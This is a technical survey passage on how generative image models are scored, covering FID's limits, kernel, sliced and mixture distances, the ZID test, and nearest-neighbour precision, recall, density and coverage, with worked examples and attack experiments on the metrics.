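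Chen (2026) proves in *What FID Hides* that for every distribution with some spread, there is a different distribution with the same mean and covariance, so the Fréchet distance between them is zero. One example is the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance or, if the original is already Gaussian, a distribution that independently takes one of two equally likely values along each principal direction. For any target with 2,048 features, Berthet and colleagues place 4,096 points equally far from its mean, two along each principal direction. With suitable weights on the points, their Fréchet distance to the target is exactly zero.

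Chen then looked for actual images that exploit this. The experiment started with 512 images of random noise, each 64 by 64 pixels. With the network frozen, it adjusted their pixels by gradient descent until the mean and covariance of their Inception embeddings approached those of a reference set of ImageNet photographs. The final images still looked like noise but had an FID of 24.7, while 512 real photographs that the optimisation had not used had an FID of 58.6. A repeat on CIFAR-10 gave 31.1 for the noise and 76.0 for real images.

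The real photographs score so poorly because 512 images are far too few. A covariance matrix estimated from 512 points has nonzero variance in at most 511 directions and none in the other 1,537. By chance, two sets of photographs from the same source lack variance in different directions, and this mismatch adds to the distance between them. The excess shrinks quickly as the sets grow. In Chen's measurements on CIFAR-10 features, two sets of real images scored 24.3 against each other with 2,000 images in each, and 1.99 with 25,000. The noise images had a further advantage because they were optimised to fit the reference sample itself, including its chance features.

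The comparison of 24.7 with 58.6 shows that images can come close to the right moments without looking like anything recognizable, but noise would not necessarily get a better FID than photographs in the usual protocol with 50,000 images.

Another of Chen's tests separates the effect of sample size from the effect of the features' shape. It compared real CIFAR-10 features with artificial two-peaked features drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance, without adjusting them to match the particular sample. With 2,000 points per set, the artificial features scored 24.5 and real ones scored 24.3. With 25,000 points, the scores were 2.00 and 1.99. Larger samples reduced the inflation, but FID still could not tell the two-peaked features from real ones.

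These cases were all constructed deliberately, and a generator trained in the ordinary way is unlikely to match the first two moments perfectly while getting everything else wrong. When Chen varied classifier-free guidance (a setting that makes samples follow their class more closely but somewhat reduces variety) on a pretrained ImageNet model, FID, KID and Chen's own score were all best at the same one of the four values tested. FID's failure to measure anything beyond the first two moments is more worrying when someone optimises a model against FID or a similar metric.

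### More than one Gaussian

One repair is to fit a better description to each cloud. Luzi and colleagues replace the single Gaussian with a mixture of several. If the real mixture has components ν_i and the generated mixture has components κ_j, their score, WaM, is

$$\mathrm{WaM} = \min_{\gamma}\sum_{i,j}\gamma_{ij}\,W_2^2(\nu_i,\kappa_j)$$

where γ_ij is the amount of mass that moves from component i to component j. Each W₂² in the sum comes from the Gaussian formula, and choosing γ is a small transport problem between a few dozen components instead of thousands of images. With one component on each side, fitted to the same features, the formula gives the Fréchet distance.

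For Inception-v3, WaM takes the logarithm of the features to spread out the many values near zero, then fits a mixture of 15 Gaussians. Fitting the mixture and computing the score takes about two minutes longer than computing FID. The larger drawback is the number of parameters WaM must estimate from limited data. The 15 full covariance matrices have about 31 million distinct entries, while 50,000 images provide an average of only about 3,300 per component, in 2,048 dimensions. WaM is therefore probably affected much more than FID by small sample sizes.

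### Kernel distances

KID avoids fitting any distribution. Mikołaj Bińkowski and colleagues proposed it in 2018. It needs a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two embeddings are, and it compares similarity within each set to similarity between the sets. With "avg" for the average over all the pairs named beneath it,

$$\mathrm{KID} = \underset{i\neq j}{\mathrm{avg}}\; k(x_i,x_j) \;+\; \underset{i\neq j}{\mathrm{avg}}\; k(y_i,y_j) \;-\; 2\,\underset{\text{all } i,j}{\mathrm{avg}}\; k(x_i,y_j)$$

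$$k(x,y) = \Big(\frac{x\cdot y}{d}+1\Big)^3$$

with d = 2,048. If the two sets come from the same distribution, a real and a generated embedding are on average as similar as two real ones, and the three terms cancel. The first two averages leave out the comparison of an embedding with itself, which makes the estimate unbiased: its expected value is the same for small and large samples, unlike FID's. A side effect is that KID can come out slightly negative. The estimate does get noisier as the samples shrink.

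The third power in the kernel determines which differences KID can register. In one dimension, k(x, y) = 1 + 3xy + 3x²y² + x³y³, and substituting this into the formula gives, for large samples,

$$\mathrm{KID} = 3(\Delta m_1)^2 + 3(\Delta m_2)^2 + (\Delta m_3)^2$$

where Δm₁, Δm₂ and Δm₃ are the differences between the two distributions' averages of x, x² and x³. KID therefore adds the third moment to what FID compares, and stops there. For the normal distribution and the coin, all three differences are zero, so KID is zero too. They first differ in the average of x⁴, which is 3 for the normal and 1 for the coin.

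KID also did not detect Chen's noise images, although the optimisation had matched only two moments. It was practically zero for both the held-out photographs (0.0000086) and the noise (−0.000052). A probable reason is that the third-moment term has the smallest weight in the kernel.

A Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), removes this limit. As Bischoff and colleagues explain, a distance with this kernel is zero only if the two distributions are identical. For the normal and the coin, with σ = 1, it is about 0.04. However, the user has to choose the bandwidth σ. The distance shrinks towards zero if σ is very small, because no two points count as similar, or very large, because all of them do. A common rule sets σ to the median distance between points. CMMD, a more recent score, uses a Gaussian kernel on CLIP embeddings.

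### Sliced distances and MIND

Since transport is easy in one dimension, another way around the problem is the sliced Wasserstein distance, which Karras and colleagues used on image patches. MIND, the Monge Inception Distance of Berthet and colleagues, picks a random direction u, computes the dot product of u with every embedding, sorts the real values and the generated values, and averages the squared differences between values of the same rank. It repeats this for M directions and averages the results:

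$$\mathrm{MIND} = \frac{3d}{nM}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big|\,\mathrm{sort}(u_i\cdot x)_j-\mathrm{sort}(u_i\cdot y)_j\,\big|^2$$

Berthet and colleagues chose the factor 3d, about 6,000 for Inception, to make MIND's values about the same size as FID's, and it has no theoretical meaning. In their tests, 100 to 1,000 directions were enough.

The table compares the distances on the example of the normal distribution and the coin, assuming unlimited samples.

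| Distance | Normal against coin | Zero when |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Wasserstein distance | 0.40 | The distributions are identical |
| Fréchet distance | 0 | Means and covariances agree |
| KID | 0 | Moments up to the third agree |
| Gaussian-kernel distance, σ = 1 | 0.04 | The distributions are identical |
| MIND | 1.21 (3 × 0.40) | The distributions are identical |

The evidence that MIND can use 5,000 images instead of FID's 50,000 comes from a diffusion model (a generator that turns noise into an image in many small steps) trained on 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet images. During training, MIND on 5,000 images closely followed FID on 50,000, especially in the later stages. With 5,000 images per set, MIND reliably gave generated images a larger distance from real images than it gave a second set of real images, whereas FID needed more than 10,000 per set. On a specialised chip, computing MIND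 on 5,000 images was more than 100 times faster than computing FID, not counting the time saved by generating fewer images.

Berthet and colleagues also damaged sets of real images by blurring them slightly, adding faint squares, or mixing in 1% to 10% celebrity faces, and checked how often each score ranked the levels of damage correctly. With 5,000 images or more, MIND did better than FID on all three types of damage, but no better than a Gaussian-kernel distance. MIND and the kernel distance were also about equal at ordering five training checkpoints of the model. MIND's advantage over kernel distances in these tests is therefore mainly speed and memory. It's also unclear from these tests whether 5,000 images are enough to separate rival models whose scores differ by a few hundredths, because the checkpoints all came from one model.

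If two clouds in a high-dimensional space differ in only a few directions, most random directions are nearly perpendicular to those and show almost no difference, as Bischoff and colleagues point out. Projecting onto a random direction can also hide a difference that is present along every original axis. Suppose each of 2,048 features is an independent fair coin in one set and an independent normal number in the other. The true squared distance is about 828. But a projection onto a random direction adds up 2,048 small independent terms, and this sum is very nearly normal for both sets, so MIND is below 0.001. Inception features depend on each other, so the real case is much less extreme. Still, the guarantee that MIND is zero only for identical distributions doesn't ensure that it is large when the distributions are far apart.

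Berthet and colleagues attacked the scores by matching moments. They took 4,096 copies of a single picture and adjusted the pixels of each copy to move its embedding towards one of their 4,096 target points. The changes were invisible until magnified 100 times, so a person would still see one picture repeated 4,096 times, which is about as little variety as a generator can produce. The attack reduced FID to 11.2% of its original value, a Gaussian-kernel distance to 12.2%, and MIND to 31.1%. The part of FID that comes from the means fell the most, to 2.6%.

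MIND held up best but still lost more than two thirds of its value. The Gaussian-kernel distance did only slightly better than FID, even though in theory it responds to all moments. A wide bandwidth could explain this, because it makes the kernel nearly a low-order polynomial, so the first moments dominate.

### A test with a direction: ZID

All these scores return a distance, without indicating whether chance could have produced it or what kind of difference caused it. Chen proposes ZID (Z-resolved Integrated Diagnostic) to add both. It starts from the similarity of pairs of images within each set. Let U_r be the total similarity over all pairs of real images and U_g the total over all pairs of generated ones, for m real and n generated images. ZID uses two combinations:

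$$W = \frac{U_r}{m-1}+\frac{U_g}{n-1}, \qquad D = U_r-U_g$$

W is large when images resemble others in their own set more than images in the other set. If the similarity is a kernel, W carries the same information as a kernel distance such as KID. D adds new information. It is negative when the generated images are bunched together, which makes U_g large and indicates too little variety, and positive when they are scattered too widely. FID and KID can't distinguish these cases because swapping the two sets doesn't change their values.

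Chen computes W and D with three measures of similarity: a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth, one with a much narrower bandwidth, and a measure that uses ranks in a graph linking similar images. That gives six numbers. ZID rescales each by its mean and standard deviation under random shuffling of the labels "real" and "generated", and converts it to the probability r that a normal variable would be at least as extreme. With the six probabilities in increasing order, the score is

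$$S = -\log\ \min_{i}\ \frac{6\,r_{(i)}}{i}$$

The score depends on the minimum, so one very unusual number is enough to make it high. If the minimum exceeds 1, the score is 0. To get a p-value, ZID shuffles the labels again, usually 499 times, recomputes the whole score each time, and counts how often a shuffled score is at least as high as the real one.

The held-out photographs in the noise experiment had a ZID score of 0.86, with a p-value of 0.328, so there was no evidence of a difference. The noise images scored 17.2, higher than all 499 shuffled scores. Chen cautions that this comparison doesn't give a proper p-value, because the optimisation had used the same reference set.

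A broader test used real CIFAR-10 features, reduced to 128 dimensions, and altered them in eight ways, with 200 images per set. For each kind of change, Chen checked how often a score rated a severe version worse than a mild one. Guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for the changes that left the mean and covariance intact, and for one that reduced variety:

| Change to the features | FID | KID | ZID |
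|---|---|---|---|
| Curved dependence between features | 45% | 61% | 92% |
| Skewed distribution | 50% | 61% | 100% |
| Heavier or lighter tails | 52% | 48% | 100% |
| Two peaks instead of one | 55% | 59% | 83% |
| Less variety | 27% | 64% | 100% |

FID was at chance on the first four, as the theory predicts. It did worse than chance on the last, probably because with so few images a tighter cloud has less sampling error, which outweighs the loss of variety. For a simple shift of the mean, all three scores were right at least 98% of the time. MIND was not in this table, but in another of Chen's tests it detected a slight loss of variety in 18% of trials, compared with 97% for ZID. That test used samples of 200, far fewer than the 5,000 images MIND is meant for.

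In Chen's guidance experiment, the sign of D showed whether samples were too scattered or too bunched. At guidance 1, ZID classed the samples as too scattered for all six ImageNet classes in the test. At 2, 4 and 8, it classed them as too bunched. FID was higher at 1 and 8 than at 2, but did not indicate that the causes were opposite. The p-value is less useful for comparing generators. When Chen tested several pretrained models against real images, the p-value was typically the smallest that 499 shuffles allow, because none of the models is perfect and a few hundred images are enough to show it. The ZID score also grows with the number of images, so two scores are comparable only at the same sample size.

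### The embedding stays the same

KID, WaM, MIND and ZID compare the two sets of embeddings in different ways, but they all start from the same embeddings. An embedding network maps many different images to the same point, so two sets can have identical distributions of embeddings but different distributions of images, as Bischoff and colleagues note. For example, Inception-v3 averages away the position of a pattern before any distance is computed.

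The moment-matching attack used this freedom by changing the pixels of each copy until its embedding had moved far but the picture looked almost the same. Its targets were artificial points that shared only a mean and covariance with real data. If someone instead used the embeddings of real photographs as targets and got close to every one, the two sets of embeddings would nearly coincide. FID, KID, MIND and ZID would then all give near-perfect scores, whatever the images looked like.

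## How are precision and recall measured on embeddings?

FID, KID and MIND keep the same value when the real and generated sets are swapped. Suppose the reference photographs show dogs and cats in equal numbers and a generator draws only dogs, so it misses half of the variety. It gets the same FID as a generator that draws both animals equally often when the reference photographs show only dogs, even though half of the second generator's images show the wrong animal.

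Precision and recall measure these faults separately. Precision is the share of generated images that fall in the region of the real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall in the region of the generated ones. The dogs-only generator has precision 1 and recall 1/2. The generator that adds unwanted cats has precision 1/2 and recall 1.

Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018) borrowed the terms precision and recall from classifier evaluation in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*. They trained pairs of models with similar FIDs. Two models of MNIST's handwritten digits had FIDs of 32 and 29. One drew realistic digits but left out some of the ten, while the other seemed to draw all ten, but badly. Two models of celebrity faces had FIDs of 65 and 62. One drew reasonable faces that were too often dark, and the other drew more varied faces with more visible flaws.

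### From two numbers to a curve

Counting gets harder when both sets contain the same kinds of image in different proportions. Let the photographs be half dogs and half cats, and let the generator draw 90% dogs and 10% cats. The generator may have missed cats, which is a loss of recall, or added surplus dogs, which is a loss of precision. Sajjadi and colleagues allow every way of dividing the blame. In their definition, a generated distribution Q has precision α at recall β if it shares a common part μ with the real distribution P:

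$$P = \beta\mu + (1-\beta)\,\nu_P, \qquad Q = \alpha\mu + (1-\alpha)\,\nu_Q$$

Here ν_P is what the generator misses and ν_Q is what it adds. If μ is Q itself, precision is 1 and recall can reach only 0.56, because by then the generator's dogs account for all the real dogs. If μ is P itself, recall is 1 and precision can reach only 0.2. The pairs in between form a curve. For a finite list of categories ω, it comes from trying many values of λ in

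$$\alpha(\lambda) = \sum_{\omega}\min\big(\lambda P(\omega),\,Q(\omega)\big), \qquad \beta(\lambda) = \alpha(\lambda)/\lambda$$

At λ = 1 the two are equal, at 0.6 in this example.

Because embeddings don't come in categories, Sajjadi and colleagues pooled the Inception embeddings of both sets, sorted them into 20 clusters with k-means, and compared the fractions of real and generated images that fell in each cluster. To test the resulting precision-recall curves, they used five classes of CIFAR-10 as the reference set and let the "generated" set cover between one and ten classes. Sets with four and six classes had similar FIDs, but the four-class set had lower recall and the six-class set had lower precision.

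*Revisiting Precision and Recall Definition for Generative Model Evaluation* (Simon, Webster and Rabin, 2019) extended the definition of precision-recall curves to arbitrary distributions and linked the curves to the error rates of classifiers that separate real from generated samples. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (Sykes, Simon and colleagues, 2025) estimates entire curves by classification. Most papers, though, report one number for precision and one for recall, computed with a different method.

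### The nearest-neighbour version

Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, dropped the proportions. They ask only whether an image lies in the region that the other set occupies, however thinly. The procedure is:

1. Embed 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images with the ImageNet classifier VGG-16, keeping the 4,096 numbers after its second fully connected layer.
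2. For each real embedding, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other real embeddings, with k = 3, and draw a ball of that radius around it.
3. Take the union of all the balls as the region of real images.
4. Count the share of generated embeddings inside the region. This is precision.
5. Draw balls around the generated embeddings in the same way and count the share of real embeddings inside them. This is recall.

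Write x_i for the N real embeddings, y_j for the M generated ones, and r_i and s_j for their distances to the k-th neighbour in their own set. With B(c, r) for the ball of radius r around c, and 1[·] equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}\mathbf{1}\Big[y_j\in\bigcup_i B(x_i,r_i)\Big], \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\Big[x_i\in\bigcup_j B(y_j,s_j)\Big]$$

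The balls are small where embeddings lie close together and large where they are sparse. A larger k fills more gaps in the region but also covers more space where no real image belongs. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues chose k = 3 because it usually kept precision and recall away from 0 and 1.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested their measure on four setups of StyleGAN, a GAN that generates human faces. Setup A used heavy truncation, which restricts the generator's random input to typical values, improving quality but reducing variety. Setups B and C had progressively more variety, and C's faces were starting to distort. In setup D, nearly every image was broken. FID was best for C and almost equal for B and D. The new measure gave A high precision and low recall, and gave D much lower precision than the rest. The clustering method performed badly, giving near-perfect scores to B, C and D and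 the lowest precision to A. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that truncation packs many generated images into a small region, which then forms clusters without any real images. They ranked the setups by eye.

### An example on a line

Suppose the embeddings are single numbers, with real points at 0, 1, 2 and 10, generated points at 0.5, 1.2, 1.5 and 5, and k = 1. The ball around each real point extends to the nearest other real point.

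| Real point | Radius | Ball | Generated points inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 | 0.5, 1.2, 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 | 1.2, 1.5 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 to 18 | 5 |

Every generated point lies in the ball around some real point, so precision is 1. The generated point at 5 isn't close to any real point, but the ball around the real outlier at 10 is wide enough to contain it.

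For recall, the balls around the generated points run from −0.2 to 1.2, from 0.9 to 1.5, from 1.2 to 1.8 and from 1.5 to 8.5. They contain the real points 0, 1 and 2 but not 10, so recall is 3/4. Only the wide ball around 5 contains 2. Without that stray generated point, recall would have been 1/2, so a bad sample can raise recall.

*Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes an extreme case, a generator that outputs only the two training images that lie farthest apart. Precision is 1 because both images are real. With k = 1, the ball around each image has a radius equal to the distance between them, and no training image lies farther away than that, so recall is almost certainly 1 as well.

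### Density and coverage

Naeem and colleagues proposed replacing precision and recall with density and coverage. Both use balls drawn only around the real points, which usually include fewer outliers than the generated points. Density is the average number of balls that contain each generated point, divided by k. Coverage is the share of balls that contain at least one generated point.

In the example, the generated points 0.5, 1.2 and 1.5 each lie in two balls and 5 lies in one. Density is 7/4 = 1.75, so it can exceed 1. Coverage is 1, because even the ball around 10 contains a generated point. The stray 5 contributes less to density than the other points do, but the average is still above 1 and doesn't reveal the bad sample.

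Their main advantage is a known value for a perfect generator. If both sets come from the same distribution, the expected density is exactly 1. The expected coverage is close to

$$1 - \frac{1}{2^k}$$

for large sets of equal size. A real point's ball is empty only if its k nearest points, out of both sets together, are all real, and each of them is real with probability about one half. Naeem and colleagues chose k = 5 and 10,000 images per set, which gives 0.969. Precision and recall have no such formula. For two samples from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian, they came out at 0.68 and 0.67, while density was 1.06 and coverage 0.97.

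Naeem and colleagues then moved one Gaussian away from the other and placed a single outlier in one of the sets. When the outlier was among the real points, precision began to rise again as the generated set drifted towards it. When it was among the generated points, recall began to rise again as the set drifted the other way. Density and coverage barely changed. In another test with ten clusters, they gradually moved the generated points from nine clusters into the tenth. Coverage fell steadily, but recall didn't fall until the tenth cluster held 90% of the points, because a region stays in the union as long as a few points remain there.

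The effect also appeared on images. Adding roughly the most distorted tenth of StyleGAN's samples to the rest raised recall by more than 11% on celebrity faces and more than 15% on bedrooms, but raised coverage by less than 2%.

By definition, precision and recall do not depend on what share of each set lies in each region it covers. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) points out that the nearest-neighbour estimate is still affected by these shares, because its radii depend on how densely the points lie.

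### What the embedding contributes

Neighbours are found in feature space, so a flawed picture lies in the same balls as a good one if their embeddings are close. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also tried features from VGG-16's convolutional layers, the kind that LPIPS uses, but found the fully connected layer considerably better. They suggest that the convolutional features depend too much on exact positions, and that even 50,000 images rarely include two with the same layout. Inception-v3 features gave very similar results to the fully connected layer they chose.

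The choice of network matters more when the images are unlike ImageNet photographs. Naeem and colleagues used two versions of VGG-16 to score good-looking MNIST digits generated by a GAN. The density was 0.047 with the trained network and 0.491 with a randomly initialized one that had a 64-dimensional output. The higher score better matches how the digits look, though the correct value is unknown.

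Distances in high dimensions cause a separate problem. Suppose the real embeddings are spread at random over the surface of a sphere of radius 1. With many dimensions, two random directions are almost perpendicular, so any two real points, even nearest neighbours, are about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart unless the number of points is astronomically large. Every ball then has a radius of about 1.41. A generated point at distance r from the sphere's centre is about √(1 + r²) from each real point, so it lies inside all the balls if r is less than 1 and outside all of them if r is more than 1. A generator that always returned the centre would get a precision of 1, while one whose points lay just outside the sphere, at r = 1.1, would get 0.

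Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2023), in *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity*, proved this for spheres and reported the same behaviour for cubes, Gaussians, celebrity faces and CIFAR-10 images. Recall has the opposite bias and is high when the real set lies inside the generated one.

They fix this with a second version of each measure that swaps the roles of the balls. For precision, the second version is the share of generated points whose own ball contains a real point. For recall, it is the same as coverage. Because the second version is biased in the opposite direction, they report the smaller of the two values for each measure and call the results symmetric precision and recall.

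On the line example, symmetric precision is 3/4, but this apparent improvement comes from rejecting the wrong point. The point 1.5 fails because its small ball (1.2 to 1.8) happens to contain no real point, while the stray 5 passes because its ball reaches 2.

### How much k matters

Vashist and colleagues scored one set of 10,000 images from iMF-XL/2, a one-step image generator, against 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They used Inception features and changed only k.

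| k | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 1.06 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 1.08 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.07 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.10 | 1.00 |

*ROMS-IMLE* uses Inception features with k = 3, while *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) uses them with k = 5. In the table, increasing k from 3 to 5 alone adds 0.09 to precision and 0.10 to recall, so figures from two papers aren't comparable unless k matches.

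The coverage column also matches the formula for a perfect generator, which gives 0.50, 0.88 and 0.97 for k = 1, 3 and 5. By this measure, a one-step model is as varied as ImageNet itself, but its recall is lower than that of real photographs. When Vashist and colleagues used 10,000 real training photographs in place of the generator's images, with k = 1, recall was 0.52, against the model's 0.44. Precision was almost the same for both, at 0.51 for the photographs and 0.52 for the model.

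Other tests in the same paper probe the balls more directly. Two sets of points in a plane, arranged as two different pentagons, got perfect precision, recall and coverage, and a Fréchet distance of 0. Vashist and colleagues also encoded 5,000 photographs with the compression network of Stable Diffusion, added noise to the codes and decoded them. The noise visibly damaged the pictures, but precision and recall on DINOv2 features stayed at 1.00 at every noise level. This setup makes high scores easier to get, because the reference set contains the undamaged original of every picture, while a generator's flawed image has no such close match.

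The problem also distorts model rankings. In a benchmark with DINOv2 features and k = 1, a one-step version of IMM had a higher recall than the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 (0.38 against 0.35), although its FID was worse (8.11 against 1.92). Stray samples with wide balls, like the 5 in the example, are a likely cause.

### The case against all of them

By 2025 there were many variants, and their inventors had tested each one mostly on the fault it was meant to fix. Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025) collected the known failures into one set of tests in *Position: All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed*. They ran six pairs of measures on artificial data, where the right behaviour is known, and wrote pass criteria that a program could check. The table shows a selection of the tests, and its last row covers all 14 that check whether a measure does what it is meant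 to do.

| Test | Precision | Density | Recall | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted Gaussian with one outlier | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Clusters disappear one by one | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| All but one cluster thin out together | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| One wide cluster replaces two | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Sphere inside or outside another | fail | fail | fail | fail |
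| Large gap in one dimension, many others identical | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Passed, out of 14 | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

Across all six pairs, the best fidelity measure passed 9 of the 14 tests and the best diversity measure passed 7. Both belong to a probabilistic variant of precision and recall. The symmetric measures passed the sphere test, which they were built for, but each passed only five tests in total.

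The test with one differing dimension is the most worrying for images. Euclidean distance combines the differences across all dimensions, so the many identical dimensions mask a large difference in one. A single consistent flaw in a generator, confined to a few features, could probably go undetected for the same reason.

Räisä and colleagues conclude that no existing measure can establish whether a model is good in absolute terms. Density, for example, is 1 for a perfect match but reached about 200 in some high-dimensional tests. To compare models, they advise choosing a measure suited to the fault that is likely. They recommend against ordinary precision and recall when outliers matter, but recommend precision, together with probabilistic precision and recall, for detecting lost or invented clusters.

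They also respond to the objection that toy data are unrealistic, arguing that a measure that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complex ones. Others may object that some tests are irrelevant or badly designed, but they reply that every measure would still fail some tests if a few were removed. They accept that an imperfect measure can be useful if its users know which failures apply to their data. The first argument is reasonable for outliers and lost clusters, which occur in real image sets, but weaker for a pair of nested spheres. The number of failures also partly reflects how strict the criteria are.

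### Repairs since then

Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025) responded to the demand for a score with an absolute meaning in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*. They want a score of 0.7 to mean the set is as good as a mixture of 70% good samples and 30% bad ones.

Clipped density changes density in three ways. It caps each ball's radius at the median radius. It caps each generated sample's credit at 1, so that good samples can't make up for bad ones. It then divides the result by the score that the real images get against each other, and caps the quotient at 1. On the line, the ball around 10 shrinks to the stretch from 9 to 11, the stray sample at 5 gets no credit, and the raw score is 3/4. The real outlier at 10 lies in no other real point's ball, so the real points also score 3/4 against each other, and the final score is 1 despite the bad sample.

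Clipped coverage counts the generated points in the ball around each real point, up to k, instead of only checking whether there is at least one. A correction then makes the score fall linearly as the share of bad samples grows.

There is strong evidence that density needed repair. ResFlow, a CIFAR-10 generator, had a density of 2.47, the highest of 13 models, while the good diffusion models scored about 0.65. Salvy and colleagues traced ResFlow's score to the real photographs. Of the 50,000 balls around real photographs, 48,373 contained no generated image, and four contained more than 10,000 each. Those four were centred on unusual photographs: a nearly uniform grey view of a ship, a cat against a background of its own colour, a horse that seems to have two legs, and a toy ship on a stand. Clipping the balls' radii reduced ResFlow's score to 0.00.

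The scores are harder to accept as absolute measures. The best models scored about 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and on faces, which Salvy and colleagues interpret as equivalent to 40% good samples. On ImageNet, a version of DiT-XL/2 with classifier-free guidance scored 1.00. Its raw score was 0.63, while the other rows of the same table imply a raw score of about 0.39 for real photographs. The guided images therefore lie in the dense parts of the real set more often than real photographs do, and capping the score at 1 hides this difference. Salvy and colleagues report good results on the position paper's tests and dispute some of its criteria, but say their own tests aren't exhaustive either.

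*CADMA* (2026) addresses a weakness of coverage, which is that one generated point can count for many real ones. Suppose the generated points on the line were 1, 50, 50 and 50. The point 1 lies in the balls of 0, 1 and 2 (on the edge of two of them), so coverage is 3/4, even though the other three generated points lie in no ball. *CADMA* pairs real and generated points one to one, allowing a pair only if the generated point lies in the real point's ball, and finds the largest possible number of pairs. Here only one pair is possible, so the score is 1/4. *CADMA* also limits each radius to the average radius. The gap between coverage and this score measures how far the generator puts too few points in regions that it does reach, and a corresponding count of surplus generated points measures how far it puts too many in others.

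In four tests with a known correct answer, on Gaussians and CIFAR-10 images, *CADMA* had an average error of 0.027, compared with 0.035 for clipped coverage, 0.209 for ordinary coverage and 0.213 for recall. Its lead over clipped coverage is small, and clipped coverage was more accurate in one of the four tests.

Vashist and colleagues replace the balls with average distances. Chamfer-Fidelity is the average distance from a generated embedding to its nearest real one, and Chamfer-Coverage is the average distance from a real embedding to its nearest generated one. For the original points on the line, these are 1.05 and 1.55. The stray 5 now affects the result, contributing 3 to the sum of 4.2 behind Chamfer-Fidelity. In the noise experiment, Chamfer-Fidelity rose at every step, from 31.4 to 35.0. It also clearly separates StyleGAN-XL from DiT-XL/2 (76.2 against 58.0 on DINOv2 features), although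 their FIDs are close, at 2.09 and 1.92.

An average distance has no upper limit, so a few outliers can dominate it, and its size depends on the embedding. The outlier at 10 contributes 5 of the 6.2 total in the Chamfer-Coverage sum. Closeness to a real image also doesn't exactly measure realism. On Inception features, 10,000 real photographs had a Chamfer-Fidelity of 10.59, and the one-step generator's images scored slightly better, at 10.50.

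## What does the choice of a classifier's features assume?

Heusel and colleagues used Inception-v3 embeddings instead of pixels "in order to obtain vision-relevant features". Kynkäänniemi and colleagues point out that this assumes the feature space has general perceptual relevance, and therefore that a lower FID means visibly better images.

That assumption combines three claims:

1. The embedding keeps whatever matters for the quality of the images.
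2. Whatever the embedding discards doesn't matter.
3. Equal distances between embeddings correspond to equal differences to the eye.

### What a distance between embeddings can prove

Identical distributions of images always give identical distributions of embeddings under the feature extractor φ. Different distributions of images can also give identical distributions of embeddings, because φ maps many different images to the same point.

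A bound makes this more precise. Suppose φ stretches distances by at most a factor L, so that ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for any two images. Take the cheapest pairing of real and generated images, keep the pairs, and replace every image with its embedding. No squared distance grows by more than a factor of L². The embeddings may have a cheaper pairing than this one, so the minimum can only be lower:

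$$W_2\big(\varphi(P),\varphi(Q)\big) \le L\,W_2(P,Q)$$

*The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) lists this among the standard facts about Wasserstein distances. The Fréchet distance is itself a lower bound on the squared Wasserstein distance between embeddings, which gives

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{FD}}}{L} \le W_2(P,Q)$$

A positive FD therefore proves that the two distributions of images differ, but an FD of zero doesn't prove that they are the same, because a difference could be lost at any step in the chain.

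Two-pixel images show both cases. Let the embedding be the average brightness, for which L = 1/√2. A black image (0, 0) and a white one (1, 1) are √2 apart, and their embeddings are 1 apart, the most the bound allows. The images (0, 1) and (1, 0) are also √2 apart, but both have the embedding 1/2. A generator that produced only (0, 1) would therefore get a perfect score against a reference set that contained only (1, 0).

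Even the positive result is weaker in practice. The bound applies to whole distributions, but two finite samples from the same source have a positive FD by chance. L can also be very large for a deep network. Berthet and colleagues moved embeddings a long way with pixel changes that were invisible until magnified 100 times, so a large FD can come from a difference that nobody can see.

Jia, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions*, make a similar argument with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If q is the quality of an image x, then

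$$I(q;x) \ge I\big(q;\varphi(x)\big)$$

The inequality doesn't support their conclusion that an encoder must lose information about quality unless it was optimised for quality, because the two sides can be equal. An encoder trained for another purpose could happen to keep everything relevant, so the inequality doesn't determine how much Inception-v3 loses.

### What a classifier can afford to discard

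A classifier is trained to give the same label to a sharp photograph of a dachshund and to one that is slightly blurry or has the dog further to the left. The easiest way to do that is to give the pictures similar embeddings. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues point out that the network's features need not capture any property of an image that doesn't help to identify the object.

The Inception-v3 network used for FID computes 1,008 class scores from weighted sums of 2,048 features, so at least 1,040 perpendicular directions in the feature space have no effect on any class score. FID counts differences along these directions like any others. They could in principle hold a good deal of information besides the class, but there is some evidence that they add little. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed the Fréchet distance on both the embeddings and the class scores for many training snapshots of the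 face generator StyleGAN2, and the two distances were almost perfectly correlated. They caution that the result may not hold for other architectures.

Averaging each 8-by-8 map discards more information, since it reduces 64 numbers to one. The embedding would stay the same if the 64 positions were shuffled. It still carries some indirect information about the image's layout, because each position responds to a wide area of the image, so rearranging the image itself can change the embedding.

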